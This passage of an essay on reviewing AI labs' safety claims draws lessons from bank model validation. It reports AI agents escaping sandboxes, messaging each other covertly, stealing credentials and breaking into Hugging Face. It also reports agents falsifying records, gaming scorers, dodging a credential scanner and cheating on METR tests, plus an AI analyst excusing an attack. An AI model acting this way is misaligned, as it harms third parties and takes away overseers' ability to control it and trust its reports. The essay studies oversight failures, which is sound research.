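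Even so, this is better than a single verdict of "low risk", because a reviewer who disagrees with the total can say which number is wrong and by how much. Jackson and colleagues suggest several checks that don't depend on a catastrophe. Reviewers can run sensitivity tests, as bank validators do, and keep a register of assumptions with the evidence for each, so that they know which to revisit when a more capable AI model appears. They can also validate parts of the risk model, for example by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with what the experts predicted.

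Such a trial checks only one number in the chain against observed results, as a bank checks its forecast against loan defaults, and only under the conditions of the trial. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of scarce experts to estimate the numbers that nobody can measure. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is in question.

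Analysts may also leave out the scenario that matters. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe methods for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on their prompts and connected tools. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is that analysts can't list the possible catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities. It proposes that one group invent detailed scenarios and a second, independent group estimate their likelihood and damage, as an insurance underwriter would. This resembles the separation of developers from validators at a bank, but neither group has outcomes with which to correct the other.

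Because any list of scenarios is incomplete, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect produce a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a lab decide which protection to build first, since two risk models may give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the protections in the same order. It is much less useful for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release, because that depends on how bad things could be.

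Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely a failure seems. Finance relies mostly on probabilities, though regulators add stress tests in which a bank must survive a specified severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies mostly on fixed requirements. It refuses to certify a submarine based on a probability estimate, because it holds that nobody can verify one, and accepts only evidence that someone can check, such as a measured hull strength at a given depth. It uses probabilities mainly to study new hazards for which no such evidence exists yet, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

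Touzet and colleagues would like AI developers to meet fixed requirements of this kind for the most severe risks, but they concede that developers can't prove that current systems meet them. Engineers can use known physical laws to calculate how a hull responds to pressure, but nobody has comparable laws for a trained AI system. A lab that adopted the Navy's rule today would have to exclude its own probability estimates from the decision to release a model, and would have little verifiable evidence about catastrophic risk to replace them.

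## Safety claims that can be checked against events

One objection to the argument about missing outcomes is that many smaller things go wrong, even though labs have never had a catastrophe to learn from. Customers misuse models, filters let through requests they should have stopped, and agents do things nobody authorised. A bank checks its mortgage formula without waiting for a financial crisis, so perhaps a lab's reviewers can check its safety claims without waiting for a catastrophe.

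The strength of this objection depends on the safety claim. Some claims concern frequent events, such as how often a model's replies break the company's rules or how often a filter misses a dangerous request. Reviewers can check these much as a bank checks its predictions against loan defaults. Other claims can be tested by near misses, which do limited harm but could easily have been far worse. The claim "Our agents stay inside the limits we set" is disproved the first time an agent exceeds those limits, even if it does no harm. Only a disaster could decisively test the most serious claims. Nobody can observe that a model would not help a novice start a pandemic, so reviewers have to infer it from indirect evidence.

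### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

The closest published equivalent of a bank's backtest is deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Researchers take real conversations with the current model, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. An automatic grader counts the replies that violate company policy, and their share of all replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, researchers can measure the actual rate in the same way and compare it with the forecast, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains. Real conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented prompts do.

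OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model released in July, will violate OpenAI's harassment policy about 8.6 times per 100,000 replies. Counting violations in actual use could show that this forecast is wrong. If it is right, a million replies should contain about 86 violations, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 68 to 104. If the true rate were 50% higher, there would be about 129. The check relies on a grader to identify violations, and OpenAI says the grader may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

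The method has a mixed record so far. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that in a study of GPT-5.4, the forecast got the direction of change right 92% of the time for categories whose rate moved by at least a factor of 1.5. A blog summary, The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7, and the worst errors near tenfold. Across all categories, the method had no clear advantage over assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. That assumption works well when most rates barely move, but it cannot predict the changes a reviewer most wants to know about.

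OpenAI also published forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but it had since changed its procedure so much that it could not fairly compare them with data from actual use. It did simulate GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and came within a median factor of 1.2 of the actual rates. That shows the simulation measures rates reasonably well, but not that it can predict them for a model nobody has used yet. OpenAI says it will prioritize a proper check next time.

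Outsiders can't do the check instead, because labs usually cannot share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. The sample is also limited to the kinds of things people already did with the old model, so it is unlikely to include an agent working alone for days on a problem it can't solve.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. The table compares events inside OpenAI with what OpenAI and others were saying in public. Axios' *OpenAI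 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the 27 June alert.

| 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving each other messages and reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices late in the month. | 19 May: the research organisation METR publishes its Frontier Risk Report. |
| 26–27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board. They let the evaluation continue. | 26 June: METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. |
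| 4–8 July | The agents overload a shared server. The security team rebuilds it, evaluations resume, and the agents set up a new board. | |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into an application on another company's cloud platform, then into Hugging Face. | 9 July: OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 system card. |
| 16–21 July | An alert on 19 July starts an investigation, which connects the agents to Hugging Face a day later. | 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack. 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part. |

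*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written by one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI says the incident affected neither its customers' data nor its products.

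Axios reports that two other labs, Anthropic and Meta, said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

### Which earlier claims held

OpenAI's claim about containment failed when the agents got out of a sandbox the company had tested and validated. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

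The system card is a harder case. In it, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help, and that it overstepped users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the incident. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, so the statement about Sol may well be true. But it covered a product, and most of the danger that week came from a model that had no customers. The card's low rates of misbehaviour also came from coding tasks, which are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it is stuck for days on a hacking exercise.

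METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating was so common that METR's estimate of how long a task Sol could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the cheating. Even so, two weeks before the attack, METR called it "a reassuring sign" that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. One reason it gave was OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use. The inference holds only where the monitors are running. METR did warn that ordinary testing before release could not validate this kind of assurance, because doing so requires deep access to a lab's internal systems.

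### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's report of May 2026 is a better test case because it contains judgments about whole companies, not only about one model. For this pilot, which covered February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

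The first judgment held up well. Nobody had authorised the agents to work together or attack anyone, though this was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense because OpenAI staff had started every agent. METR had also found that agents routinely overreached or deceived when tasks were hard. The July evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

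The judgment about hiding also held up, but the test was easy. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack within a day of starting a serious investigation. But according to Greenblatt, the agents seldom tried to deceive people and were instead trying to fool the automatic scorer. The investigation also began more than seven weeks after the first sighting by OpenAI staff. METR had assumed that an investigation was already under way, and OpenAI was much worse at starting one than at carrying it out.

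The evidence on shutting agents down is weaker. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board, and the agents had a new one within days. But the security team was dealing with an outage and did not yet understand what the agents were doing, so this was not the determined effort METR had in mind.

METR also said agents were weak at strategic judgment, and the July incident supports that. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not contain, and they gained nothing from it. METR also forecast that things would get worse within months. The summer's events are consistent with that direction, though one incident can't show how fast. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a later, second exercise, for August to October, whose judgments reviewers can compare with those from the first.

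Most of the evidence about safeguards still comes from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at agent behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and did not ask them to assess how effective its safeguards were. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the company had used findings from the investigation to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour, which tends to make such an estimate too optimistic.

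### Replaying past incidents

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had tried something that looks like a backtest of its safeguards. Earlier in 2026 it gave staff limited access to a model trained to work for very long periods, and the model did some things that its release tests had missed. It was told to post its results only to an internal chat, but it broke out of its sandbox and also posted them on a public website. In another case it got around a scanner meant to keep it from using a credential. OpenAI withdrew access, improved the training and built a monitor that checks whole sessions, whereas older controls had checked one action at a time.

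To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model with the new safeguards on in a small set of the internal environments where it had misbehaved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, without giving a number, and that OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, a model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. It seems fair to call the effects low-severity, but a reviewer might grade the attempt more harshly.

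The replay resembles a backtest because it tests a new system on known past events. It is weaker for several reasons, the first of which OpenAI mentions in a footnote. A borrower's past default is a fixed fact, but a model that misbehaved last month may behave well when it runs again, because its output is partly random and OpenAI can't rebuild the environment exactly. In a hypothetical case where the lab replays 20 incidents, the model misbehaves again in 12, and the monitor catches 9 of those, the catch rate is 75%. Counting the eight runs without misbehavior as successes would inflate it to 85%.

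The incidents had also shaped the safeguards. Banks try to test a formula on loans that the developer did not use to build it, but here no incidents were held back for testing. And the set contained only misbehaviour that somebody had noticed, which is the kind a monitor is most likely to catch. A fairer test would use new incidents or incidents from another lab.

OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Both statements can be true, because the first concerned the long-running model in everyday internal use and the attack came out of cybersecurity evaluations. But someone who read only the first would have got the wrong impression of how well OpenAI was containing its agents that month.

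### Revisiting old Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires each new Risk Report to cover noteworthy cases in which the company's protections changed or departed, even temporarily, from what the last report described, and how those cases affected the overall risk. The report must also assess whether decisions on internal use made since the last report still look reasonable, and list changes to Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals and any goals the company missed.

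The first duty shows a reviewer whether the protections described in a report existed in practice, which is how the gap in the contractor filters became known. If nearly every revision over several reports finds that the risk was higher than stated, the drafters are probably optimistic, and the reviewer can allow for that when reading the next report. Missed roadmap goals are evidence of how well the company predicts its own safety work, since the goals are the closest thing in the policy to a forecast that can be checked against a result.

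Anthropic must review its practices and decisions, but it is not required to report how the risk judgments in its previous report, such as "very unlikely", compared with what happened. Most of those judgments could not be scored anyway. A drafter could add claims that can be scored, such as how many times the company expects an agent to bypass a control before the next report. Anthropic also decides which cases are noteworthy.

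Judging a decision by whether it was reasonable is better than judging it by its outcome, since a reckless release may do no harm. This only works if someone wrote down the reasons when the company made the decision. Otherwise reviewers will be tempted to remember better reasons than the company had.

### From near misses to catastrophes

Aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents and use them to find root causes, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes. The method works when the small event and the large one have the same cause and differ only in how many barriers failed. OpenAI's system card makes a similar assumption when it says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. If agents leave their sandboxes 40 times a year and monitors miss one escape in 20, a reviewer can expect about two unnoticed escapes a year without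 having seen any. (The numbers are invented, and the sum fails if whatever helps an agent escape also helps it avoid the monitors.)

What happened in July gives some support to this reasoning. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings and sent each other forbidden messages more and more often as training went on. In some cases the training had rewarded the probing. These events could be counted, had the same apparent cause as the attack, and were visible before it, but OpenAI plotted the trends only afterwards.

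It is much harder to predict the size of a large failure from small ones than to predict its kind. Cotra writes that the typical publicly known case six months earlier was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. When she joined the investigation, she expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. Past incidents had pointed to the right kind of misbehaviour, cheating on hard tasks, but gave little hint that a thousand agents would pool their work. Banks had the same difficulty when they extrapolated from ordinary operational losses to enormous ones.

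Minor and severe failures sometimes have different causes. A refinery can reduce slips and finger cuts for years without making an explosion any less likely. Similarly, a low rate of harassing replies is almost no evidence about the risk of sabotage, although the same safety documentation covers both.

Records of near misses are also selective. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its limits and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. This doesn't show that agents never evade monitoring, because an agent that succeeded would be missing from the list. METR acknowledges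 that companies may have failed to catch or report much worse cases. In July, more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications were easy to spot, but they were tests of a technique.

The inference is weakest once a lab starts training its models to stop producing near misses. OpenAI is now doing this, for example by rewarding agents that stop safely when a task is impossible. Incidents should then become rarer, either because the models have improved or because they have learned to misbehave where nobody is looking. A reviewer would expect the count to fall in both cases, so a fall rules out only that the training had no effect. METR made the same point before the attack, writing that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more. Cotra doubts there will be another warning as clear as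 this one.

To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know why the behaviour went away. METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would run the models again in similar situations, search the training data for earlier examples, and retrain without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, by which time the lab may well have replaced the model.

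## Reviewers who must work at the research frontier

To find out why a kind of misbehaviour went away, a reviewer may have to retrain a model and see what changes. Few people can do that, and a bank validator seldom has to do anything like it. This difference is an argument against copying the bank template.

The argument is that a bank can hire a validator who had no part in building the model, because bank validators apply textbook methods to familiar kinds of models. A lab reviewer often has to invent the test first, and the people who can judge a new test are mostly those who designed it or trained the model. A lab would therefore have to choose between reviewers who are independent and reviewers who understand the evidence, although effective challenge needs both.

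### Textbook methods and unfamiliar models

Bank validators can rely on established methods for most of their work. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that a model's theory should be "generally supported by published research and sound industry practice". A validator who doubts a mortgage formula can look up how other banks forecast defaults and which variables researchers have found useful. A lab reviewer who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities can read research on the question, but no industry has a settled way of answering it.

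Banks have had a research frontier too. Before the 2008 crisis they traded collateralised debt obligations, securities that pay investors from a pool of loans in order of priority. The safest slices lose money only if many loans default together, so their value depends on how strongly defaults cluster. Many banks estimated this with a formula called the Gaussian copula, which summarises the clustering in a few correlation figures. A validator could confirm that the bank had coded the formula correctly and still miss that its correlations were far too low for a nationwide fall in house prices. Machine-learning credit models later caused a milder version of this problem, because a validator can't easily see why a model with thousands of parameters turned an applicant down.

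Bank validators also had to review models that textbooks didn't yet cover, but the derivatives example mainly shows that they struggled, so it gives little reason to copy their system. Banks also had advantages that labs lack. The same products stayed on the market for years, long enough for academics to publish criticisms and for other banks to learn from them. And a bank that can't interpret its machine-learning credit model can still count the defaults. Lab reviewers get a new model every few months and, for the most serious claims, have no outcomes to check against.

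### GPT-5.6 Sol and a test that stopped working

Lab reviewers can sometimes start from an existing method, though. METR has measured the 50% time horizon of many models. It gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the model's chance of completing a task drops to half. When METR ran this test on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task ruled out. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests used for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

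METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 20 hours, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating. The same results therefore put the time horizon below 20 hours, above 20 hours or at exactly 20 hours, respectively. Discarding attempts also removes data where they are scarcest. For Sol, it left METR with no data on several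 of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement. More runs would narrow each interval but wouldn't help a reviewer choose between the figures, because that choice depends on whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. METR could repair the tasks and try again, and it thinks prompts and the wording of instructions affect how much a model cheats. But it would then be designing a new test, and Sol might find other loopholes. Lab reviewers have to keep rebuilding their tests, though they may not have to invent one for every model.

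The failed test still gives a rough lower bound on Sol's ability if cheating is counted as failure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But a safety reviewer needs an upper bound more, and the test no longer provided one. METR turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

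That conclusion is probably right, because fully automated research is a much higher bar than anything METR had seen a model do, and a reviewer can tell that a model is far below a bar without measuring it precisely. But the test was supposed to make up for weaknesses in the fallback evidence. The company under review supplied the scores, and a trend can't reveal a sudden departure from it. As models approach the threshold, reviewers will be less able to rely on this kind of reasoning and will have more need of a working test.

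Bank practice suggests another response. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a single test is rarely enough, and they allowed a bank that can't quantify a model's uncertainty to adjust its calculations so that the output errs on the severe side. A lab that followed this advice would take the highest of the three figures and ask whether its protections would be good enough if that figure were true. This would often be too strict, but it would give the lab a reason to pay for better tests. If the lab could instead assume the lowest figure, it would benefit when a test breaks. The agencies added that conservatism doesn't excuse a bank from improving its model, and the same applies to a lab's tests.

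### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

The argument depends most on the claim that only insiders are able to criticise. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in practice by examining a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

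DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both abilities are necessary, DeepMind only needs to show that one is missing. DeepMind itself built the model, designed the tests that support its claim about Gemini, and drew the conclusion.

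The review team's six members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby. Reviewers break the argument into claims, supporting arguments and evidence, then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt that a step holds. The case succeeds only if no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. The members read the case separately before discussing it, so that the first opinion voiced would not sway the others. They then checked the logic and the cited literature, worked out ways the model could do harm, and wrote three counter-arguments.

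The reviewers found a serious gap in the first part of DeepMind's argument, which offered little more than an analogy with human employees to show that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, on one estimate, cost the UK alone $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders into the market in 45 minutes. Both were accidents that required no stealth, only access to an important system whose ordinary checks failed, and a scheming model could submit the same kind of change. Knight Capital is the weaker example because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident, a threshold that only the CrowdStrike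 failure passes.

On the second part, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the stealth tests were related, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. The team tried to calculate how strongly each result favoured DeepMind's claims, but published verbal grades instead because the figures would have been too subjective and the results overlapped.

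Their view of the system itself was much poorer. DeepMind had clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, and that was nearly all the contact. The reviewers could not tell:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research
- whether "model" meant the trained model alone or included tools, memory and filters
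- which employees would use it, for what work and under whose supervision
- whether DeepMind had done a hazard analysis and simply not published it.

These gaps affected the verdict. "Internal deployment" might mean DeepMind only or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The reviewers concluded that they needed very rigorous evidence, partly because it might mean all of Google. An answer from DeepMind might have changed that conclusion. The reviewers also judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though it may have been a research paper.

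Bank validators face a milder form of this problem with models bought from vendors. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still want the bank to validate the product. The bank can at least compare the vendor's forecasts with its own customers' behavior, while Barrett and colleagues had only the published documents.

Even so, the team did better than the competence argument predicts. Its members had built neither the model nor the tests, yet between them they noticed many of the eventual findings on first reading. Those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering saw the problems most readily, so competence did matter, but people outside a lab can have this general skill in judging safety evidence. The team lacked knowledge of this particular system, most of which DeepMind could have given them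 in a few documents. Banks routinely give their validators such documents.

Insiders probably keep an advantage in hands-on testing. A model's score depends on how well the tester prompts it and what tools it gets, and people who work with the model every day are likely to be better at prompting it and choosing its tools. Barrett and colleagues do not list rerunning DeepMind's tests among their review steps, although DeepMind had released the tests. They could say that the tests might understate Gemini's stealth abilities, but not by how much.

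The trade-off between independence and competence is therefore real but narrower than the argument suggests. It also matters what a reviewer is independent of. METR designed the time-horizon test and then reported that it had failed. This left METR without a headline number, but it had no product whose sales depended on Sol's result, even though OpenAI had the right to review its post. At DeepMind, the people who designed the tests also worked for the company that wanted to use the model. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and its partners ask for "sufficient independence" and say that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the organisation chart. A generous reading would let a lab rely on its own experts, but the lab would still need someone without a stake in the launch who could tell whether their review was rigorous.

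### Six days at OpenAI

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. All three study this kind of misbehaviour professionally, and OpenAI gave them unredacted records, including the models' private reasoning. Even with this skill and access, they had trouble, mainly because there was so much material to review.

They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six, over three visits. Their picture of the incident changed each time.

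| 2026 | What they had | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study the board | The agents' reasoning about ethics and the main kinds of message; the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity |
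| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts from a simple keyword search, many of them new | How the agents divided up the work, who coordinated it, and that some had falsified their records |

A reviewer who had stopped after the first visit would have had a skilled team and real access but a misleading sample. The investigators discovered this by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that had written it. With the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely agent behind another six, but could not identify the author of the remaining one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7%, so the sample supports "over 95%" a little better than "well over 95%".

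The competence argument concerns improvised tests like this one, which worked. A second improvised test also worked. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. To check the method, they hid a known time, estimated it and compared the two. Over about 139,000 comparisons, the median error was about 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. A bank validator would recognise this as testing a model on data withheld from its development.

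The reviewers could not answer some questions because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack. They had no way to query it or run it again under different conditions.

The volume of text was harder to overcome. The roughly 1,300 transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words) each. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the total to 10,000 novels, which would take about 27 years to read at one a day. So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for this and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold between the first and last visits. It also switched off the cybersecurity filters that had got in the way.

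The three investigators used AI agents because they couldn't read the evidence themselves. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents at their own expense, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. This was more than the investigators could absorb, and they said they lacked the time to read much of what the searches turned up about large joint projects and team structures.

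### Faults in the AI analysis

Some of the agents' errors were ordinary. An early draft figure left out a large amount of data, which the investigators did not realise for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed all the falsified records. The investigators noticed them in follow-up work and ran a dedicated search, which found 96 affected transcripts but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board.

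Errors of judgment were more worrying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked by the investigators to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the agents' own message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers approved.

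The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they fear that this made their account too charitable. They think a careful human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but they also write that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both claims seem right, so reviewers of large incidents will often have to accept a faulty analysis or go without one.

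One hurried investigation is too little to support Albergotti's conclusion that using AI to police AI got a real-world trial and fell short. The agents helped three people reconstruct the outline of a very complicated attack, and better prompts, which the investigators were still adjusting, might reduce some of the faults. But Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that incidents seem to be getting harder to understand faster than better AI is making them easier to understand. He said it had helped this time that the agents reasoned in readable English and were not much more capable than people, and that investigators had no strong reason to expect their AI analysts to sabotage the work. He doesn't expect such conditions to last.

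### Challenge that depends on the lab's own model

Effective challenge has to come from people who are objective and informed, and relying on an AI analyst can undermine both qualities. The reviewer reads a summary, can't easily check it against the source, and may not know which questions to ask. If the lab also built the analyst, the reviewer's formal independence matters less, because the analyst brings any blind spots from its training into the review.

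At OpenAI the overlap was even closer, because the investigators used Sol to analyze attacking agents, some of which ran on Sol. They saw no case of Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The episode with the stolen credentials shows that a second Sol analyst gives little protection against this.

Reviewers can partly remedy this by reading the passages behind every decision-relevant claim themselves. Greenblatt and his colleagues tried to do this, but found many passages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Reviewers can also test the analyst as they would any other model, by adding transcripts with known deceptions and counting how many it reports and how many it excuses. This would give them an error rate, at least for the kinds of deception they thought to plant. A bank that uses generative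 AI to check its credit models would need a similar test, which the 2026 guidance does not provide.

Another company's model would be less likely to share the lab's blind spots. But labs guard their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of it, so it would probably hesitate to send 1,300 full transcripts to a competitor. The reviewer could instead run a freely downloadable model on the lab's own computers, or use an older model whose behavior is better known. Either would probably be weaker than the lab's newest system. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt considered about as capable as the agents it was studying, had difficulty following what they had done.

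## Small safety teams motivated by mission

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI analysts because three people could not read all the evidence. The labs' safety teams are larger, but they are small next to the companies they work in, and many of their members took the job because they fear what AI could do. Bank validators don't need that kind of motivation, because the bank sets their pay and reporting lines so that finding faults is in their interest. The labs have few such arrangements, so their internal review depends heavily on how people committed to the mission behave when a finding is inconvenient.

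### How many people work on safety

No frontier lab publishes the number of its safety staff alongside the number of its researchers. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison, and asked how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety team, counting each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams but left out the numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number.

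The most detailed outside count is the post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The only figure for the total number of lab employees is a guess by Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes her estimate that the 1,386 signers of a petition to slow AI development were 8–10% of all frontier-lab staff.

| Figure | How someone arrived at it | Main uncertainty |
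|---|---|---|
| 604 technical safety staff worldwide, plus 500 in policy and other non-technical work (2025) | Team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then an intuitive guess for each organisation | A reader suspected the true number was 50–100% higher |
| 30 of them at Google DeepMind | Same | Another reader put the team above 40 |
| "10+" at Z.ai (2026) | The company's survey answer | Covers product safety, such as blocking misuse |
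| 14,000 to 17,000 employees at all frontier labs (2026) | Arithmetic from Wang's guess | Includes everyone, not only researchers |

The reader who suspected an undercount had noticed that each new edition of the post raised the figures for past years. Some of the increase is harmless, because the newest edition assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. But the post's author conceded that the count may be too low for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that it misses people who work on safety part of the time.

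Dividing 604 by Wang's totals gives about 4%, or 7–9% if the true number is twice 604. Many of the 604 work at nonprofits, so this overstates the share at the labs. It also understates the share among researchers, because the labs' totals include salespeople and lawyers. The calculation supports no estimate more precise than "a small minority."

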